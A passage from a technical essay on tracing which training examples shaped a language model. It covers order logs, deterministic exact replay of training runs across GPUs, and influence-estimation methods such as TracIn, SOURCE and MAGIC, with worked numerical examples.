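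It is harder to reconstruct which examples the model saw if the run crashed. Suppose a run crashes at step 10,400 and the last full checkpoint is from step 10,000. If the data loader returns to step 10,000 along with the parameters, the run repeats 400 batches, and the first pass over them has no effect on the final model. If the loader instead continues from where it stopped, the final model never learns from those 400 batches, although a data order recomputed from the seed would still include them. SwaFlow saves the loader's position in each full checkpoint. MaxText, another training library, has a loader that works out the next record from the seed, the machine's share of the data and the step number. It needs no saved position, but whoever restarts the run must supply the right step.

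Some loaders shuffle by drawing at random from a buffer of a few thousand examples held in memory, and a crash erases that buffer. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists unclear handling of buffers at restarts as a practice to avoid.

Engineers also skip batches that coincide with loss spikes. If they skip 200 batches at step 50,000, the model next trains on the examples planned for step 50,200, and every later lookup is off by 200 steps unless someone recorded the skip.

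Even the shuffling method can change during training. The developers of Marin 32B, an open language model, traced faults in their shuffling to a linear congruential permutation, which works by repeated multiplication and addition. They switched to a Feistel shuffle for the cooldown, the last stage of training. Regenerating the order of examples therefore requires knowing the shuffling method and seed used in each stage.

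A developer can detect most of these problems by saving a hash of each batch's tokens during training. At 32 bytes per step, the hashes would take up less than 8 megabytes for a 2-trillion-token SwaFlow run. If a regenerated batch does not match its saved hash, the developer knows the batch is wrong but cannot recover the original from the hash. The full list of identifiers takes up only a few gigabytes, so developers have little reason to rely on the seed alone.

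### Examples that exist only during the run

Some training examples never appear in the corpus. SwaFlow's main models are a mild case, because they learn by recovering text from randomly corrupted versions of it. The tool can find the text used at a step, but nobody can regenerate the corrupted version the model received, because the released checkpoints don't include the state of the random-number generator.

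Reinforcement learning depends far more on such data. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To regenerate an answer from a seed, a developer would need the exact parameters that produced it, which usually requires replaying the run exactly up to that point. One different token can change the rest of the answer, then the next update, and then every answer after that. The developer should save the answers as the model produces them.

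The log should contain every answer the model gave to a prompt, including the unsuccessful ones, along with each answer's score and the version of whatever did the scoring. Many methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reward each one according to how far its score is above or below the average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training pushes toward the first with a weight of 0.75 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.25. Without a record of the three failures, an investigator couldn't work out how strongly the run reinforced the success.

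The log should also identify the parameters used to generate each answer. Large systems often keep generating answers while training continues, so an answer may come from a model several steps old. If the model can search the web or run code, the developer has to save the results it received, since the same search may return something else the next day. Some systems keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so the log needs an entry for each use. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* counts the buffer's size and priorities, and the seeds of the simulated environments, as part of the training order.

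A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 answers per step and 4,000 tokens per answer would produce about 16 gigabytes of text. The main difficulty is that the developer has to decide to save it before the run starts.

### What the order reveals with ordinary checkpoints

An order log becomes much more useful when the developer has also saved checkpoints. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, where they measured memorisation, defined as how training on a sequence affects the model's ability to predict that sequence. This is the special case of influence where the query is the training example itself.

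Checking whether the model predicts a sequence better after training on it doesn't work, because the model is getting better at predicting nearly all text. Lesci and colleagues used a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the improvement on text the model never trained on:

```
memorisation(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(held-out) − Y_{g−1}(held-out)]
```

Here g is the step at which the run used a group of sequences, and c is a checkpoint at that step or later. Y_c(g) is the average log-likelihood that checkpoint c gives to the group, and g − 1 is the checkpoint just before the run used the group. If the group's log-likelihood rises from −5,000 to −4,930 while held-out text's rises from −5,020 to −4,960, the estimated memorisation is 70 − 60 = 10 nats per sequence.

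The estimate assumes that training has no effect on a group before the run uses it, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the group would have improved as much as the held-out text if the run hadn't used it. A near-copy later in training would break this second assumption, because the group would then have improved more than the held-out text even if the run hadn't used it. To reduce this problem, Lesci and colleagues chose models trained on a deduplicated corpus.

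Those models came from Pythia, a suite of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published the processed training data and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences, so the model saw about a million sequences between neighbouring checkpoints, and Lesci and colleagues treated each million as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and 2,000 from the held-out data, then scored them with 96 of the existing checkpoints, so they didn't have to train any models.

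Just after the model trained on a group of examples, how strongly it had memorised them rose and fell with the learning rate. That memorisation then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups had no detectable memorisation left, and the most recent groups had the most. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest kept none. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter model was a good predictor of the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model.

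Pythia's developers had earlier found that an example's position in training did not affect memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspected that the two studies disagreed because they used different measures and statistics. Wei and colleagues' experiments with planted texts are strong evidence that position does matter, because the researchers controlled when the texts appeared, although many of the texts appeared repeatedly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied word-for-word memorisation in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found shifts at around steps 5,000 and 20,000. From about step 10,000, it became possible to predict which sequences a model would memorise.

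Lesci and colleagues' estimates are averages over groups, so the forum member can't use them to learn what happened to one post. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of records to score individual sequences. The score is how much a sequence's update reduces the squared distance between the model's parameters and their final values. They sampled sequences from the actual training order of 18 runs, each with 154 checkpoints, and estimated each update from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

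The estimates were checked against exact scores by retraining three 1,000-step stretches of the smallest model and saving the parameters at every step. The correlation was 0.62 for the stretch starting at step 1,000, 0.81 for the one at step 10,000 and 0.95 for the one at step 100,000. The parameters change faster early in training, so a checkpoint goes out of date sooner. Even with an exact score, an investigator couldn't tell which example caused a particular behaviour, because the score measures movement toward the final parameters rather than change in the model's answer to a query. The method also treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent.

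The order can also help a developer recognise a copy of their model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, took sequences from a model's order log and measured the likelihood a second model assigned to each. If the second model derives from the first, it should tend to assign higher likelihoods to sequences that came later in the first model's training. If it was trained independently and the original order was random, any correlation between likelihood and order is due to chance. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and in all but six cases the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test needs many sequences because the likelihoods of single sequences were noisy. It also needs the order within one stage of training, because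 the developer doesn't shuffle data between stages.

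## Reproducing a training run exactly

An order log identifies the data used at every step, but running the same data through the same code in the same order can still produce different parameters. A developer therefore needs exact replay, which means rerunning all or part of training so that every parameter is identical to the last bit. The developer can then replay the run without one example, and any difference in the resulting parameters must come from removing it.

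### Why the same data and seed can give different parameters

Computers store a model's parameters as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216. Just above that, it can represent only even numbers and has to round the odd ones. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 therefore depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

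```
(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218
```

In the first line, rounding wipes out each 1 as it is added. A training step involves billions of additions, in every matrix multiplication and in summing the gradients of a batch. Anything that changes the order of these additions can change the last digits of the parameters, so the next step can start from slightly different numbers.

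On a GPU, the order in which numbers are added can depend on timing. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. When the program computes gradients for attention, many processing units each compute part of the result and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of addition, and therefore the result, can differ between two runs on the same GPU. Parallel computing doesn't always have this effect. A test in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets bitwise identical results every time.

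*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of addition also changes when the setup does. Training on four GPUs instead of two divides the sums at different points. How the communication library combines the GPUs' partial sums depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network between them. Some software times several kernels (GPU programs for one operation) and uses the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change which kernel runs. A software update can also replace a kernel with one that adds in a different order.

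Fixing the order isn't enough to reproduce a run exactly if the hardware changes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a × b + c, which a chip can round once at the end, or once after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also gives different numbers on different platforms, because each has its own generator.

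Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on an AMD GPU and again on an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting state and the same data in the same order. On web text, the two runs' losses differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% and a maximum of 13.34%. For a loss of 2.5 nats, 0.75% is about 0.02 nats, or half the initial effect of the passage that Speck and Shepard inserted into GPT-2's training data. An investigator comparing two such runs could easily mistake a difference caused by rounding for the influence of a training example.

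The gap in these runs is probably larger than in most training, because they used MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper but more sensitive to rounding. When Rhyner and colleagues split the model over four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-token predictions changed in MXFP4 as in the more common 16-bit format.

### What an execution log records

An execution log records the settings of each training step beyond the data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025, revised 2026) describes a system that uses such a log to retrain a model without selected examples. The system writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch, the part of a batch that the GPU processes at once. The training program adds up the gradients of several microbatches before each update.

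| Field | Bytes | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the list of examples | 8 | Checks that the separate list matches this record |
| Random seed | 8 | Regenerates the microbatch's random numbers |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the update |
| Optimizer step | 4 | Shows which update the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the number of examples |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
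| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged record |

The tag is a short fingerprint, so the system needs a separate file that lists the examples' identifiers in order. In Abdullah X's tests, this file was five to eleven times as large as the records. Together, the records and the file were 0.2% of the size of one base checkpoint for Pythia 160M, 0.037% for Pythia 2.8B and 0.019% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Abdullah X describes the base checkpoint as holding both the model and the optimizer state, but the files contain only 3.3 to 4 bytes per parameter. AdamW keeps two averages for each parameter, so a full checkpoint needs at least 6 bytes per parameter if each number takes two bytes, and 12 if each takes four. The most likely explanation is that the program saved the base checkpoint before the first update, when AdamW had no averages yet. A later checkpoint would be larger, making the log's share even smaller.

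The percentages also depend on the length of the run, because the log keeps growing while a checkpoint stays the same size. Pythia 2.8B's original training used about 146 million sequences. At the rate of Abdullah X's test, which had one sequence per microbatch, a log of that run would take up about 30 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the base checkpoint. With 16 sequences per microbatch and eight-byte identifiers, it would take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

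### How the replay works

The log is useful only if the training environment stays fixed. Abdullah X pinned the exact versions of the model, data and software, kept the same GPU and number format, and turned on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms. The program also resets the random seed for every microbatch, so a replay can start from any checkpoint without a count of the random numbers already used, and removing one example doesn't change the random numbers in later microbatches.

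The program must also add up the examples' losses instead of averaging them, because removing an example from an average changes the weight of the others. Suppose four examples have gradients of 4, 1, 2 and 1 for some parameter. Their average is 2, and each example counts for a quarter. Without the first example, the average is 1.33, and each remaining example counts for a third. The sum falls from 8 to 4, a change equal to the removed example's gradient.

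To remove examples, the developer returns to a checkpoint saved before the run first used any of them. The program then follows the original log, but replaces each removed example with a dummy sequence that has zero weight. If an update has no examples left, the program skips it, because AdamW would still change the parameters when the gradient is zero, through its running averages of past gradients and its weight decay.

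Abdullah X wanted to show that this works after the developer has deleted the examples' text. The proof compares two runs from the same checkpoint, one that still has the text on disk but gives it zero weight, and one that no longer has it. Suppose the two runs have identical parameters and optimizer states before some microbatch. Both use the same remaining examples, dummies, seed and learning rate, so in a deterministic environment they must compute the same gradient and make the same update. They are therefore still identical after the microbatch. Since they started out identical, it follows by induction that they remain identical to the end.

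The experiments tested whether real software meets the proof's assumptions. Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples for Pythia 2.8B, and the two runs matched in all 2,775,208,960 elements of the model and in the optimizer state. The runs also matched for Pythia 160M with each of four sets of removed examples, and for Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of the 4,000 examples removed from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors.

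The paired runs shared most of their code, so a bug could have affected both without causing a mismatch. Replays with nothing removed reproduced the original run exactly for all three models, which is more useful for tracing.

An exact answer can also show that the data barely mattered. The Llama models trained with and without the 400 examples scored almost the same on questions about those examples. The training had probably taught the model little. The model assigned an average probability of 0.165 to answers that stayed in its training data, compared with 0.88 for a reference model that other researchers had trained separately.

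These tests are far from replaying the training of a large model. Each ran on a single GPU, started from a finished model and continued training for at most 1,266 updates, which took less than an hour. The method also works only if the developer sets it up before training, because it needs the log and a suitable checkpoint from the run. The earlier the developer used the data, the more of the run it has to repeat.

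### "The model without this data" can mean several models

Abdullah X's system blanks out removed examples, but a developer could also drop their rows from each microbatch, or pack the remaining examples into new, full microbatches. All three methods train on the same remaining data. Abdullah X compared them on Pythia 160M by measuring the Euclidean distance between the final parameters and those of the blanked run.

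| Examples removed | Number | Distance after dropping rows | Distance after repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 0.1% | 20 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| Middle 1% | 203 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| Late 1% | 203 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| Random 5% | 1,013 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

These distances show that the parameters differ, but not whether the models behave differently or which one has forgotten more. The choice of method made about as much difference for 20 early examples as for 1,013 random ones, and much less for 203 late ones. The amount of training left after the first removal seems to matter more than the number of examples removed, as expected if small differences grow from step to step.

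Repacking leads to a different model because it changes which examples share an update. In exact arithmetic, dropping a row from a summed loss has the same effect as giving it zero weight. But dropping a row also changes the shape of the microbatch, and the GPU may then add its numbers in a different order. Much of the distance after dropping rows may therefore come from rounding.

This also complicates using exact replay to measure influence. Removing an example changes the rounding in every later step, so the difference between the two runs includes both the example's own effect and any differences that grew from the rounding changes. To separate the two, an investigator could replay the run several more times, each time replacing a different, unrelated example, and see how much the answer to the query varies. Speck and Shepard's copies with random characters served a similar purpose.

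The right method depends on the question. If someone asks what the model would be like if the company had never collected their posts, repacking is a close match, since the developer would have filled the space with other text. An investigator who wants to know what a suspicious file did to this particular run should prefer blanking, because it leaves the rest of the run unchanged.

### Exact training on many GPUs

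Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, and the resources needed to make such a run exactly reproducible depend on what they want to be able to change later.

Making a run exactly repeatable on the same kind of GPUs, with the work divided among them in the same way, no longer slows training much. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, based on figures that NVIDIA engineers published in October 2026. Some operations slow down far more. Qiang and colleagues report that a fixed order of addition cuts the speed of attention's gradient calculation by up to 37.9%, because processing units must wait for one another. They rearranged the work so that the units start on different parts of the gradient, making the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. They expect most other operations to lose little speed.

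Besides Abdullah X's seven fields, the execution log for such a run should include the type and number of GPUs, how the developer divided the model and the batch among them, the communication method and the chosen kernels. These rarely change, so the program can record them at the start and after each change. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeating reinforcement-learning experiments exactly with Megatron for training and vLLM for generating answers, shows how much detail this can require. Its setup involves fixing the communication algorithm, setting the workspace of the matrix library and uninstalling FlashAttention-3, a fast attention program. The simplest way to preserve such details is to archive the whole software environment.

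Crashes and repairs often force developers to continue training on a different number of GPUs, and Rhyner and colleagues designed CertiSum to keep the results bit-for-bit identical when that happens. In MXFP4, the products that the GPU adds up are whole numbers multiplied by a shared power of two. If the absolute values of these whole numbers add up to less than 16,777,216, single precision can represent every partial sum exactly, so no rounding occurs and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In a test on web text, at least 99.2% of matrix results met this condition. CertiSum checks the condition during training and uses slower exact arithmetic wherever it can't confirm that it holds.

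Training Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with CertiSum produced identical parameters and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. They also stayed identical when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number or arrangement of GPUs every 40 steps, while ordinary MXFP4 training diverged right after the first change. The largest test used only four GPUs. Training steps with CertiSum took 16 to 22% longer on source code than on web text.

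Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn carried out a much longer exact run, training Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order, rounds the same way on every chip, and computes each random number directly from the seed and a position. They designed it to give the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, so outsiders can check single steps on their own machines. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each new segment repeated some steps of the one before, and the team compared hashes of the results to confirm the restart was exact.

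The training took 27.8 days. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch on the same machines, it would have taken about four days. They trained mostly with 8-bit numbers because their exact 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on a single machine with eight GPUs. The 8-bit model's final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit model trained on the same data.

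| System | What can change without affecting the bits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing | 2% slower |
| CertiSum | Number and arrangement of GPUs, AMD or NVIDIA | 11.8 to 60.5% slower than ordinary MXFP4 with larger inputs |
| Open-1B | Number and type of processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as PyTorch, before hashing |

The cheapest option, a log that works only on the original hardware, may no longer allow an exact replay when someone needs to trace an example. A complaint may arrive years after training, when the developer has replaced its GPUs and nobody maintains the old software. The log would then be enough for an exact replay only if the developer had kept some of the old machines running.

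### What large developers report

Companies mostly want to reproduce training runs exactly so they can find bugs. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that deterministic training is increasingly standard practice in industry. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that ByteDance uses in production to compare two runs operation by operation and find the first point where their numbers differ. Once engineers have controlled the harmless sources of variation, a mismatch is strong evidence of a fault. The tool has diagnosed more than twenty problems, some of which existing checks had missed.

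AMD also offers a deterministic mode in its training software. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes this mode from fixing the seeds, which barely slows training, and discusses how much performance the mode sacrifices. A deterministic mode is still weaker evidence of reproducibility than a completed replay. ByteDance's tool needs two runs to match only up to the first fault, so its success doesn't show that the company could reproduce months of training from start to finish.

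Reinforcement learning gives companies another reason to want calculations that match bit for bit. One program usually generates the model's answers and another trains it, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a run on Qwen3 1.7B in which the probabilities match exactly. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), which Tencent engineers helped with, addresses the case where the two programs divide the model among GPUs differently.

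If a developer could regenerate a model's old answers exactly, they wouldn't need to store them all for tracing, but an ordinary deterministic mode isn't enough for this. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions one at a time on one GPU, then in groups of four on four GPUs. Seven of the 32 answers changed in PyTorch's deterministic mode, while none changed with CertiSum.

Even a perfect log can't reproduce a hardware fault. ByteDance's tool has found silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without any error message. If that happened during the original run, a correct replay would give different parameters from that step on. A developer can find the step by saving a hash of the parameters and optimizer state after every update. Donaghy and colleagues did this for Open-1B. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, but they expect to remove most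 of that time by computing the hashes on the GPU. Hashes only locate the fault, so the developer also needs a checkpoint from after that step to continue the replay beyond the fault.

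## Checkpoints and tracing influence through the training path

Exact replay can test only one removal at a time. An investigator might suspect any of ten million files of teaching a model to write insecure code, and nobody can repeat the training ten million times. If a program can use calculus to work out how a tiny change at one step would carry through to the final model, it can score every training example in one pass over the run, which takes less computation. Methods that do this differ in how closely they follow the run, and that determines which checkpoints, batches and optimizer states a developer has to keep.

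### How a removed example's effect carries forward

In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the learning rate η times the batch's average gradient. If step k used a batch of B examples and one of them had gradient g, the parameters after the step would differ by (η/B)·g without that example.

The next step then starts from slightly different parameters, so its gradient is slightly different too. For a small difference δ, the gradient changes by about H·δ. Here H is the curvature, a matrix that gives how much each part of the gradient changes when each parameter changes. The step subtracts η times this change, which leaves a difference of (I − ηH)·δ, where I is the identity matrix. Every later step multiplies the difference again, using its own learning rate and curvature. If the run has T steps, numbered from 0, the result is:

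```
δ_final = (I − η_{T−1}·H_{T−1}) ··· (I − η_{k+1}·H_{k+1}) · (η_k / B) · g
influence ≈ q · δ_final
```

The vector q is the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. A positive result means the loss would rise without the example. Researchers call this calculation unrolling.

The earlier toy model, whose one parameter moves halfway toward each number, uses gradient descent. Its loss is half the squared distance to the number, its learning rate is 0.5 and its curvature is always 1, so each later step multiplies a difference in the parameter by 0.5. With the order 4, 0, 2, removing the 4 initially changes the parameter by 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2. The two later steps shrink this difference to −0.5, the same difference that retraining gave. In a neural network, the curvature changes along with the parameters, so the formula is only an approximation and becomes less accurate as the difference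 grows.

The multiplications determine which effects last. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps erase more than 99.99% of a difference in a direction with curvature 1, but only 1% of a difference in a direction with curvature 0.001. If the curvature is negative, the difference grows at every step.

The full formula requires the curvature at every later step, which depends on that step's parameters and batch. Software can multiply the curvature matrix H by a vector without writing out H, which for GPT-2 would have about 15 quadrillion entries. The calculation still requires the parameters at every step and, with AdamW, both running averages. For Speck and Shepard's run of 9,536 steps, saving a full checkpoint at every step would take about 14 terabytes.

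The program can multiply from either end. Starting from g and working forward gives the effect of one example on any number of queries. The author of the gear-hub post could use this, but replaying the run without the post would take no more compute and would give an exact answer. Starting from q and working backward gives the effect of every example on one query, which is what the investigator needs.

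### Estimating influence from a few checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which credits an example with the fall in the query's loss at the step that used the example, and ignores later steps. Suppose the query in the toy model is the number 4. The first step, which trains on the 4, moves the parameter from 0 to 2 and cuts the loss from 8 to 2, so the 4 gets a credit of 6. But removing the 4 would raise the final loss by 1.375, because the next two steps undo much of its effect. The unrolled formula gives 1.25 for this increase.

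If each step uses one example, the credits add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the run. TracIn is therefore closer to a record of what happened during training than to an estimate of what removing an example would do. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contains near-copies, because TracIn can credit each copy even if removing any one of them would change nothing.

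Computing the credit at every step would mean replaying the run, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

```
score = sum over checkpoints of  η · (example's gradient) · (query's gradient)
```

Pruthi and colleagues' formula for estimating a training example's influence from checkpoints requires only the parameters at each checkpoint, the learning rates and the text of the example. Its derivation assumes that the run used each example once between every two checkpoints, which is wrong for a language model that sees most of its text once. The formula also gives scores to documents that the run never used. Pruthi and colleagues interpret such a score as the influence the document would have had if the run had used it at each checkpoint. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model trained on a document, and an investigator still needs the order log to check whether it did.

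For a classifier of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones. A single checkpoint from the middle of training also matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. A developer who keeps only the last few checkpoints discards the more useful ones.

The main test of TracIn used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with wrong labels on 10% of the photos. TracIn put more than 80% of the mislabelled photos in the top fifth of its ranking, while two rival methods put less than half in theirs. This is good evidence that TracIn finds unusual examples, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict how the model changes when examples are removed from the training data.

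*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method, which multiplies gradients at a single checkpoint, against retraining. Across six short stretches of training in which small language models were learning arithmetic, the method's correlations with retraining ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. Its rankings had still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful data and ordinary web text among the most harmful, so a plausible ranking is a poor substitute for a retraining test.

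Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keep the later steps but average them. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate, average gradient and average curvature as constant within each. A segment of K steps then multiplies a difference by the same factor K times, which has a shortcut:

```
(I − ηH)^K ≈ exp(−η·K·H)
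```

SOURCE also needs the total effect of removing an example from a segment. In a direction with curvature σ, this effect is proportional to (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. This expression is close to ηK in a nearly flat direction, because later steps erase almost none of the effect. In a sharply curved direction, it approaches 1/σ however long the segment is, because only the effects of the most recent steps remain.

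Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments. SOURCE estimates the curvature and computes gradients for the training data at each checkpoint, so the amount of computation grows with the number of checkpoints. It also treats gradients and curvature at different steps as independent, an assumption that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states explicitly. This can't be quite right, because neighbouring steps have nearly the same parameters.

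To use SOURCE, a developer needs to know which segment of training used an example, but not the exact step. SOURCE estimates the example's effect averaged over the random choice of batches, so it suits a developer who has checkpoints but no order log. This average is less informative about one particular model. If training had several stages, the developer also needs to know which stage's dataset contained the example.

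### Rebuilding the whole path

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the backward version of the formula without these simplifications. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. For each training step, from last to first, it loads that step's parameters, optimizer state and batch. It then computes how the query's loss would respond to a small change in the weight of each example in the batch, and carries the gradient back one step. The calculation includes AdamW's two averages, so it follows the real optimizer.

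The difficulty is getting the training states in reverse order without storing them all. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and rebuilds the others by repeating parts of training.

For example, in a run of nine steps, numbered 0 to 8, the program trains once and saves the states before steps 0, 3 and 6. It then restarts from the state before step 6, rebuilds the states before steps 7 and 8, and works backward through steps 8, 7 and 6. After deleting the states it no longer needs, it restarts from step 3, and finally from step 0. For longer runs, it divides each stretch into smaller stretches in the same way.

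If REPLAY splits each stretch of training into k shorter ones, it stores about k × log_k(T) states for T training steps and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times, not counting the work of differentiating. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 40 stored states and five training runs. With k = 2, it is about 27 states and 14 runs.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that includes the first public versions of MAGIC and SOURCE. The library adds another way to space the saved states. The number saved is about the square root of the number of training steps, which keeps computation proportional to the length of the run. Speck and Shepard's run would need roughly 98 full checkpoints, or 150 gigabytes instead of 14 terabytes.

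REPLAY only works if the developer can replay the run exactly. The starting state is then enough, and other full checkpoints only save time. Without exact replay, even a developer who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps can't recover the 999 states between checkpoints. Engstrom and colleagues considered running the updates in reverse instead, which would require no saved states, but even simple gradient descent isn't reversible in general, and rounding errors cause problems in practice.

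A checkpoint also needs to include the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator, along with the model parameters and optimizer state. Lee and colleagues used all four to resume training their larger model after it hit a time limit at step 88,788. The last 2,765 steps took 0.7 hours, but preparing to restart took 2.35 hours, mostly because the program had to rebuild the tokenized dataset. Storing the tokenized data with the checkpoints would avoid the rebuild.

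Outsiders usually don't have these records. Quirke and colleagues note that only the final parameters of models such as Llama and Qwen are public, so researchers can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

According to Ilyas and Engstrom, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. That came to 15 minutes on one GPU for a small image classifier, but a query on a model that took months to train would take months more on the same hardware.

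### Accuracy on short training runs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of training examples and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order. With ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they removed 1% of the photos at a time. MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Ilyas and Engstrom also used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a Google language model, on three collections of instructions, and measured its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.97 in this test, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

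The predictions were also close in size to the actual losses, but became less accurate as the removed share rose toward 20%. This is expected, because the method assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects, and that removing an example has the same effect as slightly reducing its weight, scaled up.

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 queries and checked the predictions against 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, and SOURCE had 0.387. EK-FAC and TrackStar, two influence function methods that use only one checkpoint, had 0.257 and 0.184.

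Some of this gap arises because the tests measure single-model influence, which MAGIC predicts. SOURCE and the influence functions estimate something closer to an average over runs, so any effects specific to the tested run lower their scores.

To remove the error from treating AdamW as plain gradient descent, Deng and colleagues derived a corrected version of the unrolled formula, AdamW-influence. When the run loses an example with gradient g_z from a batch with total gradient g, AdamW's averages change by about:

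```
change in m = −(1 − β₁)·g_z
change in v = −2·(1 − β₂)·g·g_z
```

For example, if g is 1, the example's share of it is 0.1 and β₂ is 0.999, then v falls by about 0.0002 (exactly 0.00019). AdamW-influence follows the changes in the parameters, m and v together through the later steps, which takes three times as much memory and computing as following the parameters alone. It also requires m, v and each example's gradient at every step. For the language models, Deng and colleagues reduced this load by following small random selections of the parameters and averaging the results from ten selections.

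The scores were compared with the results of retraining runs that each left one example out of one update. With GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, the correlation was 0.43 for scores that assumed plain gradient descent and 0.83 for AdamW-influence. With Llama 3.2-1B, AdamW-influence raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. For an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.001, even AdamW-influence had a correlation of just 0.09.

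Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the approximation in the formula. The error increased with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. For examples used near the end of training, the corrected scores ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried. They also derived an estimate of each score's error that doesn't require retraining. In tests on small image classifiers, these estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so an investigator might use them to set aside the least reliable scores.

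| Method | Treatment of later steps | Records it needs besides the training data | LDS on GPT-2 in Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Ignores them | A few checkpoints, learning rates | Not tested |
| SOURCE | Averages them within segments | A few checkpoints, learning rates, segment lengths | 0.387 |
| AdamW-influence | Follows each one with approximate curvature | Order log, optimizer state and per-example gradients at every step | Not tested |
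| MAGIC | Follows each one exactly | Starting state, order log, everything else required for exact replay | 0.983 |

### Why long runs are harder

All the language-model results so far come from fine-tuning or from continuing to train a finished model. Lee and colleagues tried MAGIC on training from scratch, using models with 86 million and 152 million parameters and equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They trained the models on problems such as "multiply, then add" and measured accuracy on 200 problems in the opposite order, which never appeared in training.

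In the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while the largest number that single precision can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸. The calculation overflowed, and 44.7% of the scores weren't finite numbers.

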